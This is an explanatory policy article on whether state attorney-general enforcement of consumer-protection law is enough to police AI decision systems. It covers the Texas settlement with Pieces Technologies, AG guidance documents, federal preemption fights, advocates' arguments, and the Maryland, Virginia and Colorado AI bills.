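# Why consumer and privacy advocates say attorney general enforcement of consumer-protection law is not enough for AI

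## How attorneys general use consumer-protection law against AI companies

Every US state has a statute that forbids businesses to deceive customers, and many of these statutes also forbid unfair treatment. Lawyers call them UDAP statutes, for unfair and deceptive acts and practices. The state's chief legal officer, the attorney general (AG), usually enforces the statute, and consumers can bring at least some suits themselves. Many of these laws date from the 1960s and 1970s, but they are worded so broadly that an AG can use them against AI companies today without new powers.

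A number of consumer and privacy groups want attorneys general to enforce consumer-protection law against AI companies, but think this falls well short of what is needed. They worry mainly about automated decision systems, which are software that makes or influences consequential decisions about people, such as those about jobs, leases, loans, insurance claims or medical treatment. People often don't know that such a system was used to judge them, cases under laws against unfair or deceptive practices normally follow the harm, and attorneys general have limited staff. The groups therefore want companies to have legal obligations, such as testing and disclosure, that apply before anyone is hurt. Their opponents reply that existing statutes already cover AI and that special rules for a fast-moving technology may do more harm than good.

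Six organizations appear most often on the advocates' side. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and litigation group founded in 1994, works on privacy and civil liberties. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also founded in Washington in 1994, works on civil rights and free expression online. Consumer Reports, best known for testing products, has a policy arm that drafts and lobbies for legislation. Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, lobbies and litigates against corporate abuses. The Consumer Federation of America is an association of consumer groups. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) has worked since 1969 on the legal problems of low-income consumers and publishes a long-running treatise on state laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP).

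### What counts as deceptive or unfair

Many UDAP statutes copy Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses to police business nationally. Lawyers call these statutes "Little FTC Acts," and most of the others follow a model deceptive-practices act, according to *Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*. Because so many of the statutes copy Section 5, state courts and AGs often borrow the FTC's tests.

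The FTC set out the elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. As the FTC (2016) restated the test, a company's statement, omission or conduct counts as deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in the same situation and is material, which means likely to affect what that consumer does or decides. The test does not require intent, though a few state statutes do. A business also deceives people if it makes a claim without a "reasonable basis" for it, a doctrine that EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites from federal case law. This rule matters a great deal for AI. A company that advertises 99 percent accuracy but has never measured it breaks this rule even if the number turns out to be about right.

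A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For example, a landlord's screening software might mark down applicants of one race. An applicant who loses the apartment as a result is injured, and could hardly have avoided the injury because the landlord chose the software. EPIC argues that this kind of discrimination meets all three parts of the test. The FTC took a similar but more limited approach in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in stores, where it counted the company's failure to test the system's accuracy among the wrongs. Enforcers can therefore use unfairness law to punish a failure to test, but only after someone discovers it.

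State consumer-protection statutes differ in what they prohibit. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*, all states ban deception, many also ban unfair or unconscionable practices, and a few ban abusive ones. *Consumer Protection in the States*, the NCLC's 50-state survey (Carter 2018), found seven states with no broad ban on unfairness, though some of those laws may have changed since. Massachusetts has one of the open-ended statutes, which its courts describe as "a flexible set of guidelines," while Oregon's relies largely on a list of specific prohibited acts. An attorney general therefore has more legal grounds to act against a biased but honestly described AI product in Massachusetts than in Oregon.

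### From complaint to settlement

A case tends to begin with something the attorney general's office can see, such as a series of consumer complaints, a news story or an advertisement. If the office thinks the matter is worth investigating, it can usually issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but comes before any lawsuit. The demand requires the company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony.

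AGs also work together in multistate coalitions. The law firm Benesch expects the coalitions that investigate data breaches to investigate AI too. Coalitions sometimes start with a public letter. Reuters' *Compliance in the Wild West* (2026), a column by lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, describes two such letters. In December 2025, AGs from more than 40 states and territories wrote to the major AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and chatbots' dealings with children. In January 2026, 35 AGs wrote to xAI about sexual images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent. By late July, the companies had not publicly responded to either letter. The letters don't legally require companies to act, but a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

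Investigations that aren't dropped usually end in a negotiated agreement. This is often an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which the company makes written promises, normally without admitting fault, and a court may approve them. If talks fail, the AG can sue. Vermont's AG, for example, sued Clearview AI for collecting residents' photographs from the web to build a face-matching tool.

A court can then order three kinds of relief. An injunction makes the company stop or change what it is doing, and restitution returns money to the people who lost it. Civil penalties go to the state, and Carter found that most states allowed between $1,000 and $50,000. Texas allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations, since counting every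 affected customer gives a very different result from counting a single advertisement.

### A worked example: Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes for doctors and nurses. Systems like this sometimes produce false statements, which the industry calls hallucinations. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, or .001 percent.

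Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. At least four major hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024). The office found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about accuracy and safety. Paxton never had to prove in court that the metrics were false, and his office's press release did not include a corrected figure.

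The two sides negotiated an assurance of voluntary compliance and took it to a state district court for approval in late August 2024, as Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, recounts. Paxton announced it on September 18. The fullest summary of the terms is in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024):

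- For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its generative AI, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim.
- Pieces must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing and monitoring methods, or its use of data. It must also not hide payments to people who endorse the products.
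- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and what limitations and risks to patients it knows of or could reasonably know of. It must warn them about misuses that make errors more likely.

Pieces paid no money in its settlement with the Texas attorney general. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) describes the settlement as the first by an attorney general under a state consumer-protection act to involve generative AI, and adds that Pieces must prove its compliance whenever the state asks.

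In a statement in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company "vigorously" denied wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate. It said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention product safety, and noted that the AG could rescind the agreement after as little as a year. It also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries. That last point is fair, and it is also a reason to require a company to publish its definitions.

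Paxton secured substantial commitments from Pieces under a statute that doesn't mention AI. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier takes the case as a sign that narrowly targeted AI laws are probably unnecessary. But the agreement binds only Pieces, and its rule on metrics applies only when the company advertises one. The case was also unusually easy to start because the company's own marketing included a suspiciously good accuracy figure. An attorney general would have much less basis for a case against a competitor that publishes no such figure.

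### What AGs have told companies about AI

Because lawsuits are slow, several AGs have also published their readings of existing law. Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts was the first, in April 2024, according to Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024). Her office's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth’s Consumer Protection* lists unfair or deceptive acts that include false advertising, untested claims that a system is free of bias or as accurate as a person, and selling a system that works in testing but fails in real-world use. The last of these is closer to a quality standard than to a rule about honesty. Campbell's office also warned that a system with discriminatory results may violate the UDAP statute as well as civil rights law, and conceded that companies' use of AI is "often hidden from consumers," who cannot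 opt out of most of it.

Oregon followed in December 2024. Much of Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's* (2024) concerns familiar deceptions that now use AI, such as chatbots that pose as human, AI-written fake reviews, and "flash sale" emails for a discount that never ends. More unusually, the guidance applies a seller's duty to disclose any known material defect on delivery to an AI product whose maker knows, or has reason to know, that it regularly generates false information. This duty applies before harm occurs, but it depends on knowledge, so a company that runs few tests has less to disclose. The guidance also describes a duty to assess risks before profiling people, but that duty comes from the state's privacy act, and its UDAP statute has no equivalent.

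California AG Rob Bonta says the state's UDAP statute covers exaggerated claims about AI tools and the use of AI to impersonate or defraud people, according to *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* (Frazier, 2025). Connecticut AG William Tong addressed consequential decisions most directly. His February 2026 memorandum, summarized in National Law Review's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2026), applies civil rights, privacy, UDAP and antitrust law to tenant screening, hiring, lending and insurance claims. All of these documents give an enforcer's interpretation of the law, and a judge could disagree with it.

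### Why the dispute matters now: federal preemption

The question of whether UDAP statutes are enough for AI is more pressing because states may lose the power to add AI-specific rules. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have been trying to block such rules through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Sponsors have generally said that laws that aren't specific to AI would survive, so AGs could still enforce UDAP statutes but not the AI-specific rules.

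The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill and Senator Ted Cruz took up in the Senate. A late compromise shortened it to five years and exempted some laws, including UDAP statutes, if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition would have given defendants a new argument in every UDAP case about AI. Republican governors, AGs and state legislators objected to the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

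A second push, through the annual defense bill, failed in early December, shortly after 36 AGs wrote to Congress to oppose it. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain how its statute might override some of them.

The FTC published its policy statement, "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems," on July 7, 2026. According to EPIC, the commission suggested that a company could commit deception under Section 5 by complying with a state AI law, reasoning that such laws make developers build ideological bias into their models. On July 31, EPIC asked the commission to withdraw the statement, arguing that only Congress can preempt state law in this way. It also argued that a reasonable consumer expects a company to obey the law, so compliance can hardly mislead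 anyone. EPIC added that most state AI bills are narrow and that more than 80 percent of those introduced fail.

EPIC maintains in its filing that algorithmic discrimination is already an unfair practice, which complicates the advocates' case for new statutes. If EPIC is right, existing law reaches further than its critics sometimes acknowledge, and advocates have to base their case on detection, timing and resources.

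In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the proposal as barring states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." On its face, that phrase covers duties on developers, which build AI systems, more clearly than duties on deployers, which use them on people. A testing rule for employers who buy hiring software might therefore survive. At the end of July, EPIC wrote that Congress had passed no preemption law. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft, then under negotiation, that would impose a duty of care on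 AI firms, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

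## The advocates' argument: hidden decisions, late remedies and limited resources

In early 2025, advocates presented much of their case against relying on UDAP statutes alone in response to a Maryland bill. House Bill 1331 would have required companies that used automated decision systems, which it called "high-risk" AI systems, to assess them every year for the risk of discrimination and to tell people when a system was helping to decide about them. Violations would have been unfair trade practices under the state's UDAP statute, but consumers could not have sued for damages under that statute. EPIC's *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, written testimony from February 28, supported the bill with amendments, as did CDT and the attorney general's Consumer Protection Division. The bill got no further than a committee hearing on March 4, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection*.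 The General Assembly set up an AI workgroup the same year, and its subjects include the attorney general's enforcement authority.

The testimony and papers from other groups contain four separate claims: people don't complain about systems they don't know exist, cases come too late, attorneys general have too few staff, and UDAP statutes in many states have gaps. A legislature could fix some of these problems without passing an AI law.

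### Decisions nobody knows to complain about

Consumer complaints "often serve as the basis for an investigation," according to Kelley Drye's *AGs Celebrate Consumer Protection Week 2025* (2025), a law firm's review of attorneys general's work. This works well enough for a botched car repair, because the customer knows what went wrong and who did it. A job applicant rejected by a computer program may get only a form rejection.

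Consumer Reports' *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, a short position paper from August 2025, argues that this secrecy makes it hard to enforce existing consumer-protection, civil rights and labor laws. CDT's witness in Maryland, Scherer (2025), agreed, adding that regulators also "only rarely catch glimpses" of which companies use these tools and on whom. Scherer's main example was the health insurer Cigna. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna had secretly used an algorithm to reject policyholders' claims in bulk, and had threatened to fire a physician who pushed back. Policyholders would have seen only that their claims were denied. Scherer argued that people should not have to depend on whistleblowers and reporters to learn about such practices.

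Other well-known failures were discovered in similar ways. Journalists at MIT Technology Review tested an AI interview tool by answering all its questions in German, and the tool rated their English competency 6 out of 9. Independent researchers found that a widely used hospital algorithm was biased against Black patients.

Outside testing of this kind is also difficult. Consumer Reports' testimony to New York legislators, *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), compared AI with the products the organization normally tests. Anyone can buy a washing machine and take it to a laboratory, but a software company can cut off a researcher's access, as Facebook did when it closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. A company can also use its terms of service to stop users from sharing information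 about their accounts with researchers. It might accuse outside auditors of breaking federal and state anti-hacking laws, though it is unclear whether such a claim would succeed.

An attorney general can find out more with a civil investigative demand, but needs some reason to send one. Maryland's Consumer Protection Division also complained to legislators about secrecy. In *House Bill 1331*, Abrams (2025) called the algorithms "black boxes" and said that enforcement of anti-discrimination law had not kept up with the technology as a result. This testimony deserves more weight than the advocates' statements because the division would bring the cases, although it was also asking for more resources.

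The argument that decisions are hidden is weaker for lending. Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has given consumers rights to see and correct the information behind credit decisions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Consumer Reports says these notices are often insufficient in practice, but they at least give a rejected borrower a starting point for challenging the decision.

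Nobody knows how much harm goes undetected, and the secrecy that makes the advocates' argument plausible also keeps them from measuring it. Scherer acknowledged that CDT has no clear picture of how many companies use automated decision systems, and cited surveys that put the share using them in recruitment and hiring at from a third to the vast majority.

### Remedies that come after the decision

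Even when someone discovers a faulty system, it may have been making decisions for years. Consumer Reports points out that companies don't have to test these products before selling them. One of its examples is a tool that many hospitals across the country were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found it only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The biased hospital algorithm was supposed to identify the patients who would become sickest, but instead identified those who would spend the most on care. A developer could have looked for either problem before release.

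UDAP remedies fit this kind of harm poorly because they work best when a customer has paid for something and wants the money back. An applicant who loses an apartment because of bad screening software may not have paid the software company anything, and by the time a court orders the landlord to stop using the software, someone else is living in the apartment. Many statutes also limit what consumers can sue over. Carter found that in 21 states, a person could not bring a UDAP suit over an intangible injury, such as an invasion of privacy.

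Public Citizen argues more broadly for acting early. In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) told the House Committee on Financial Services that automated systems can turn away thousands of applicants in seconds. Branch argued that the absence of early guardrails "multiplies harms, destabilizes markets, and erodes public trust," and cited railroads, pharmaceuticals and social media as precedents. Branch doesn't examine these precedents in detail, so the testimony doesn't show that earlier rules would have prevented the damage. Branch also mainly argues against federal preemption, and wants developers to test for bias before deployment, but does not argue that UDAP enforcement in particular falls short.

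UDAP law can also apply before anyone is harmed, since it covers likely injuries and unsupported claims as well as actual losses. Carter counted 28 states, plus the District of Columbia, where a state agency could write rules defining particular practices as unfair or deceptive. In principle, such an agency might declare it unfair to sell tenant-screening software without testing it for bias, which would create a duty to test before selling under the existing statute. A company would very likely challenge such a rule in court. Some agencies have also made little or no use of this power. Mississippi and the District of Columbia had never adopted a rule, and North Dakota had adopted one, on price advertising.

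A more general reply to the timing argument is that if companies expect a penalty for selling a biased system, they have a reason to test it first, even if no law requires it. Whether they do depends on how likely they think the penalty is.

### The odds of getting caught

EPIC warned the Maryland committee that many companies would probably consider a case by the attorney general unlikely, given the office's lack of resources, and would therefore be willing to risk not complying.

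As a hypothetical example, suppose it costs a company $200,000 to test and document a hiring system properly, and a company that skips this work will pay a $1 million penalty if the attorney general brings a successful case. If the chance of such a case is 2 percent, the expected penalty is 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000. A company that cares only about money would therefore ignore the law and save $180,000 on average. For compliance to be the less expensive choice, the chance of a successful case would have to rise above 20 percent, or the penalty above $10 million.

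Under Maryland's UDAP statute, a first violation can bring a fine of as much as $10,000, and a repeat violation as much as $25,000, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025). At the $10,000 maximum, 1,000 first violations would add up to $10 million in fines. An employer that uses software to screen thousands of applicants could owe that much if the court counts each applicant as a separate violation, but not if it counts the use of the software as a single violation.

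The example leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the cost of withdrawing a product, all of which make the gamble less attractive. It also leaves out private lawsuits. EPIC was objecting to a bill that left enforcement largely to the attorney general. Scherer had the same objection and predicted "an overburdened AG's office and an underenforced law." EPIC's argument may be weaker under an ordinary UDAP statute, because consumers can usually sue as well, which should raise the chance of getting caught. But people can only sue over a decision if they know how the company made it, so private lawsuits may not add much when the system is hidden.

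It is difficult to tell whether attorneys general's offices are short of staff, because good national figures on their consumer-protection staff and budgets are hard to find. *Consumer Protection* (2021), a chapter from the National Association of Attorneys General's handbook, lists the number of people assigned to a consumer division among the things that determine how it operates, but this does not show whether divisions have enough people.

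The best national data are on cases, and they are old. Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, examined every UDAP matter that federal and state enforcers resolved in 2014, including settlements, and found 798 across all industries. States differed so much that the researchers sorted them into seven groups, from "non-enforcers" to "heavies." A company's odds of facing a case therefore depend a lot on where its customers live. The study doesn't try to explain these differences, so it doesn't show whether the inactive states lacked money or interest.

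Maryland offers a more concrete estimate of what AI enforcement might cost. The attorney general's office said it might need as many as 11 more people to enforce House Bill 1331: four lawyers, four forensic technologists, an investigator, a paralegal and an administrative officer. That would have cost up to $1.4 million in the first fiscal year and $1.8 million by fiscal 2030. The Department of Legislative Services, which advises the legislature, replied that the need for more staff was unclear because it would depend on how many complaints came in and how much work each took. The estimate covers a new law with many new duties, so it doesn't show what it would cost to enforce the existing statute against AI companies. But the request for as many technologists as lawyers suggests that a typical consumer-protection team lacks some of the skills it would need.

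President Trump's administration has cut back the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices lenders and other financial companies. Attorneys general of both parties have since hired former CFPB employees and expanded their consumer staff and their budgets for outside lawyers, according to States Newsroom's *State AGs expand consumer work as prices rise* (2026). They have also taken on more work. Experts told the outlet that states cannot fully replace the federal effort, and that large multistate cases can draw resources away from local problems. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong said he ignores no consumer complaints, but added, "You probably don't get to it as fast as you want."

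The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, usually opposes the advocates, but a 2023 paper from its Institute for Legal Reform, *French Fries to Fossil Fuels*, also describes state enforcers' resources as limited. The paper concludes that attorneys general should stop using UDAP statutes to pursue policy goals and concentrate on direct harm to consumers. The Consumer Federation of America instead wants legislatures to provide more resources. In *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025), it says it told lawmakers that AI bills need enforcement resources, among other things.

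### Holes in the statutes

Even a well-staffed attorney general's office may find that its state's statute doesn't cover the company it wants to sue. The fullest evidence of these gaps is Carter's 2018 survey for the NCLC. The survey is about consumer protection in general, not AI, but several of the gaps are in industries that now use automated decision systems heavily.

| Gap in the UDAP statute, as of 2018 | Where | AI use it could put out of reach |
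|---|---|---|
| Applies to almost no consumer transactions, because of court decisions | Michigan and Rhode Island | Nearly all |
| Exempts most lenders and creditors | 7 more states, with significant gaps or ambiguities in another 14 | Loan approval and pricing |
| Exempts insurance companies | 21 states | Claim denials and premiums |
| Exempts utility companies | 14 states | Billing and service decisions |
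| Requires the state to prove that the company acted knowingly or intentionally | 3 states | Bias that nobody at the company intended |

Because of the insurance exemption, attorneys general in 21 states could not have used their UDAP statutes against an insurer like Cigna, however good the evidence. Insurance regulators do have their own powers.

The intent requirement is poorly suited to machine learning because a system can discriminate without anyone having decided that it should. Consumer Reports illustrates bias with a recruiting engine Amazon once built, which marked down applications containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess captain." It had learned from a decade of past applications, most of which came from men. An attorney general who has to prove knowledge or intent would struggle with a case like this until someone at the company had noticed the problem and continued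 anyway.

UDAP statutes also may not cover hiring, a problem Carter's survey doesn't address. They are mostly about buying, renting and borrowing. Maryland's covers the sale, lease or rental of consumer goods, services and real estate, consumer credit, debt collection, and some purchases from consumers. An employer that rejects an applicant isn't obviously doing any of these things. EPIC asked Maryland to include workers in the AI bill's definition of "consumer."

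It is also unclear how far existing law covers developers, who may never deal with the people their systems affect. Abrams told Maryland legislators that existing law does not address developers' responsibility for discriminatory harm and, in some cases, does not address deployers' responsibility either. Massachusetts's attorney general is more confident about her state's broader statute and has warned suppliers of AI systems that it applies to them. Both may be right, since the two states' laws differ.

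Carter's survey describes the law in 2018, and legislatures have since fixed some of the problems she criticized. Maryland's penalty for a first violation, which she listed as $1,000, is now up to $10,000. New York's main UDAP statute had covered only deception, but the FAIR Business Practices Act, passed in 2025, lets the state's attorney general pursue unfair and abusive practices too.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau encouraged more changes of this kind in *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025), published in January shortly before the bureau's leadership changed. It urged states to ban "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. Enforcers can prove that a practice is abusive without showing that it injured anyone. The bureau also said that attorneys general should be able to issue investigative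 demands without first asking a court. Its most useful suggestion for hidden AI systems was that some states give attorneys general a power like its own to monitor markets and gather information about risks to consumers. The bureau was thinking mainly of junk fees, data brokers and fine print, but an attorney general with that power might be able to ask landlords what screening software they use without waiting for a complaint.

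These gaps are a better argument for stronger UDAP statutes than for AI-specific laws. If a state removed its exemption for insurers, its attorney general could challenge claim-denial algorithms along with every other unfair insurance practice. This change might also be safer from federal preemption, which is aimed at AI-specific laws.

### What the groups concede

The advocates accept that existing law is of some use against AI. Williams wrote in *AI Legislation Scorecard*, EPIC's June 2024 guide for judging AI bills, that many laws "already provide meaningful recourse for AI harms," such as civil rights violations and consumer fraud. Williams wanted enforcement agencies to use those laws alongside any new ones. This concession is larger than it may look, because AI bills like Maryland's mostly address discrimination.

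In Public Citizen's testimony, Branch similarly acknowledged that the basic obligations of fair AI, listed as bias testing, transparency and legal accountability, already govern credit, hiring and housing. Branch's complaint was that the current administration's attacks on civil rights protections could make enforcement nearly impossible.

Consumer Reports concedes the most on advertising. It told New York legislators in 2024 that companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do are "likely violating state consumer protection laws," and that laws against discrimination contain no exemption for algorithms. It still asked the legislature to look for gaps and to clarify how the laws apply to developers and deployers. By that reasoning, one of the failures described in its own 2025 position paper may already be illegal. The sepsis tool was far less accurate than its seller had claimed,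 and Texas made much the same accusation against Pieces. But Texas could start with a suspicious number in an advertisement, while showing that the sepsis tool barely worked took researchers with access to patient outcomes.

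## What the groups want written into law

Mandatory independent testing before the sepsis tool's release might have shown hospitals how weak it was before they relied on it. Consumer Reports' *Ensuring consumer protection & safety relating to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), the testimony to New York legislators, recommends such testing and many other duties for companies. EPIC's scorecard, in which Williams described what a strong AI bill should contain, includes many of the same requirements. Grace Gedye, who signed the Consumer Reports testimony, also gave feedback on the scorecard, so the two lists are not independent.

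### Notice and explanation

To deal with secrecy, the groups want companies to tell people when an automated system helps make a consequential decision about them. Consumer Reports would apply this rule to loans, apartments, promotions, insurance rates and utility bills. Williams wants the notice to arrive early enough for a person to opt out and have a human decide instead. Scherer wants it to describe which personal characteristics the system measures and how, partly because disabled job applicants can't tell whether they need an accommodation unless they know what the test involves.

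For people who have already lost a job or an apartment, the groups also want companies to explain each adverse decision in enough detail to show whether wrong information played a part, and then to let the person correct the error and appeal. Scherer's draft clause for Maryland's bill gave companies 24 hours to name the main factors in the decision, the sources of the data, and what the person might have done to get a different result.

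Scherer cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a precedent. In Scherer's account, banks began using computer-generated credit scores in the 1960s, and many consumers lost out on loans without an explanation or because of inaccurate records. Congress passed the act in response in 1970. Lenders have operated under its disclosure and correction rules for more than 50 years, which makes it hard to argue that such notices are unworkable elsewhere. But a credit file consists largely of facts that a borrower can check, such as a missed payment. A hiring system may predict badly even when all its facts about an applicant are accurate, and a right to correct them won't fix that.

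The groups also want to bar companies from using systems that nobody can explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that they can't use an algorithm if it is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Consumer Reports, Scherer and Williams would extend that rule beyond lending. This would effectively ban some systems, possibly including some that predict well, and none of the three estimates the cost.

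There is some evidence that the public likes these ideas. Consumer Reports asked 2,022 American adults to imagine that an algorithm had determined whether they would get a job interview. Eighty-three percent said they would want to know what information the program had used about them, and 91 percent would want the chance to correct any errors. EPIC cites both figures as if they applied to AI decisions in general, though the questions were about a job interview. I doubt many people would turn down free information about a rejection, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would give up for it.

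### Testing before and after release

Even with a good explanation, a rejected applicant can't tell whether a system treats one group worse than another. That requires comparing results across many people, preferably before the product is on sale. Consumer Reports wants independent testers to check consequential tools for bias and accuracy before release and regularly afterwards, under common standards and with some regulation of the testers. It also wants companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms that work about as well. Williams would also require a deployer that finds signs of discrimination to stop using the system until it fixes the problem, and a company that fails an audit to tell regulators.

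Companies usually write their own impact assessments, which cover more than test results. Williams wants the assessments to describe the training data, foreseeable misuses, any bias tests, and how the company weighed risks against benefits. EPIC argues in *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) that assessments make deployers "spend time thinking intentionally about the risks." This benefit is modest, and a company could complete an assessment without changing anything.

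Assessments may be more useful as evidence. Williams would require companies to keep them for at least five years and send them to the enforcement authority without being asked. An attorney general could then open an investigation without receiving a complaint or seeing a suspicious advertisement, although the office's busy staff would have to read the assessments first.

Consumer Reports also wants developers of consequential tools to open them to vetted public-interest researchers. It suggests narrowing anti-hacking laws, banning contract terms that unfairly stop researchers from auditing for bias, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would bring in outside investigators at little cost to the attorney general, who could use what they found.

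### Maryland's bill and the right to sue

Maryland's House Bill 1331 would have made breaching several of these duties a violation of the state's UDAP statute. The attorney general could then have taken action against a company for failing to send a required notice, without having to show that the failure misled anyone or caused substantial injury.

EPIC and CDT supported this arrangement but objected that the bill left out the section of the statute that lets consumers sue. Scherer proposed to restore it by deleting the words "except for § 13–408 of this article." EPIC noted that consumer-protection laws in all 50 states allow private suits, so the bill would have given AI companies a protection that other businesses lack. The groups are therefore content to use UDAP statutes, but they want legislatures to add specific duties and not leave enforcement to the attorney general alone.

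Williams would go further and offer statutory damages, sums set by law that people can recover without proving how much money they lost. That would help rejected applicants, who often can't put a figure on the harm. Williams also asks legislatures to fund and staff public enforcement properly. Consumer Reports did not ask New York for a private right of action, though it asked for most of the other duties.

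EPIC also wanted to delete the Maryland bill's rebuttable presumptions. If a company had followed the bill's other rules, the attorney general would have had to overcome a presumption in its favor as well as prove discrimination. EPIC called those other rules "largely documentation obligations" and did not think that following them should shield a company that discriminates. But a presumption gives companies a reason to follow the rules. Without one, a company gets less legal credit for taking care and has to rely on that care to prevent violations.

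EPIC had raised the same objection in Connecticut on February 25, 2025. It also opposed requiring only reasonable care against discrimination, arguing that civil rights laws prohibit discrimination outright and that algorithms should not be held to a weaker standard.

The groups also worried about exemptions. Maryland's bill excluded AI-enabled video games, and Scherer pointed out that some employers use games to assess job applicants. The bill also let developers withhold trade secrets. Scherer cited Theranos as a cautionary example, because the fraudulent blood-testing company had claimed trade-secret protection for information showing that its technology didn't work.

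### Why they would rather lose a weak bill

Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI, H.B. 2094, in early 2025. Industry groups asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it, and EPIC also opposed it, for very different reasons. When Youngkin vetoed the bill in March, EPIC welcomed the decision in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), saying that loopholes and exemptions would have made the law "almost meaningless in practice."

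Scherer had described two such loopholes in other states' bills that month. Some bills covered only systems "specifically intended" to make consequential decisions, so a developer could avoid the law by writing in its documentation that a person was supposed to decide. Others exempted systems whose output a human reviewed, even if the reviewer approved everything. An outsider can't easily check either claim, so a company could conclude on its own that the law didn't apply and never send the notice that would let anyone challenge that conclusion.

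This is a good reason to fix a definition, but less clearly a reason to prefer no law, because Virginia's veto also removed whatever protection the bill would have given people whose cases fell outside the loopholes. EPIC was thinking partly of other states, which it urged not to repeat Virginia's mistakes.

### Colorado's law, before and after

Colorado came closest to the groups' model but changed course before its law took effect. The act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk-management programs and carry out impact assessments. After businesses complained, the legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser both urged lawmakers to amend the act.

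In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the U.S. Justice Department moved to join the case. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, the next month. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

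| What the groups ask for | What Colorado's 2026 law provides |
|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Yes, though a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of errors | Yes for personal data, but not for scores or predictions |
| Appeal to a person | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Impact assessments | No |
| Private right of action | No |
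| Little or no right to cure | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations; ends in 2030 |

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes the amended law for dropping the duty of care, the assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and for its broad exemptions. The law largely exempts organizations covered by federal health-privacy law, and it generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms. A health insurer like Cigna would probably escape most of the law's duties.

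The remaining provisions should still make hidden systems easier to find. If a rejected applicant asks for more information, the deployer has to name the system and its developer, according to Alston & Bird. An attorney general who received several complaints about the same product could then see that they were related. But the law doesn't require anyone to check a system for bias before using it on people. Colorado's privacy act separately requires some data-protection assessments, which the attorney general can demand to see.

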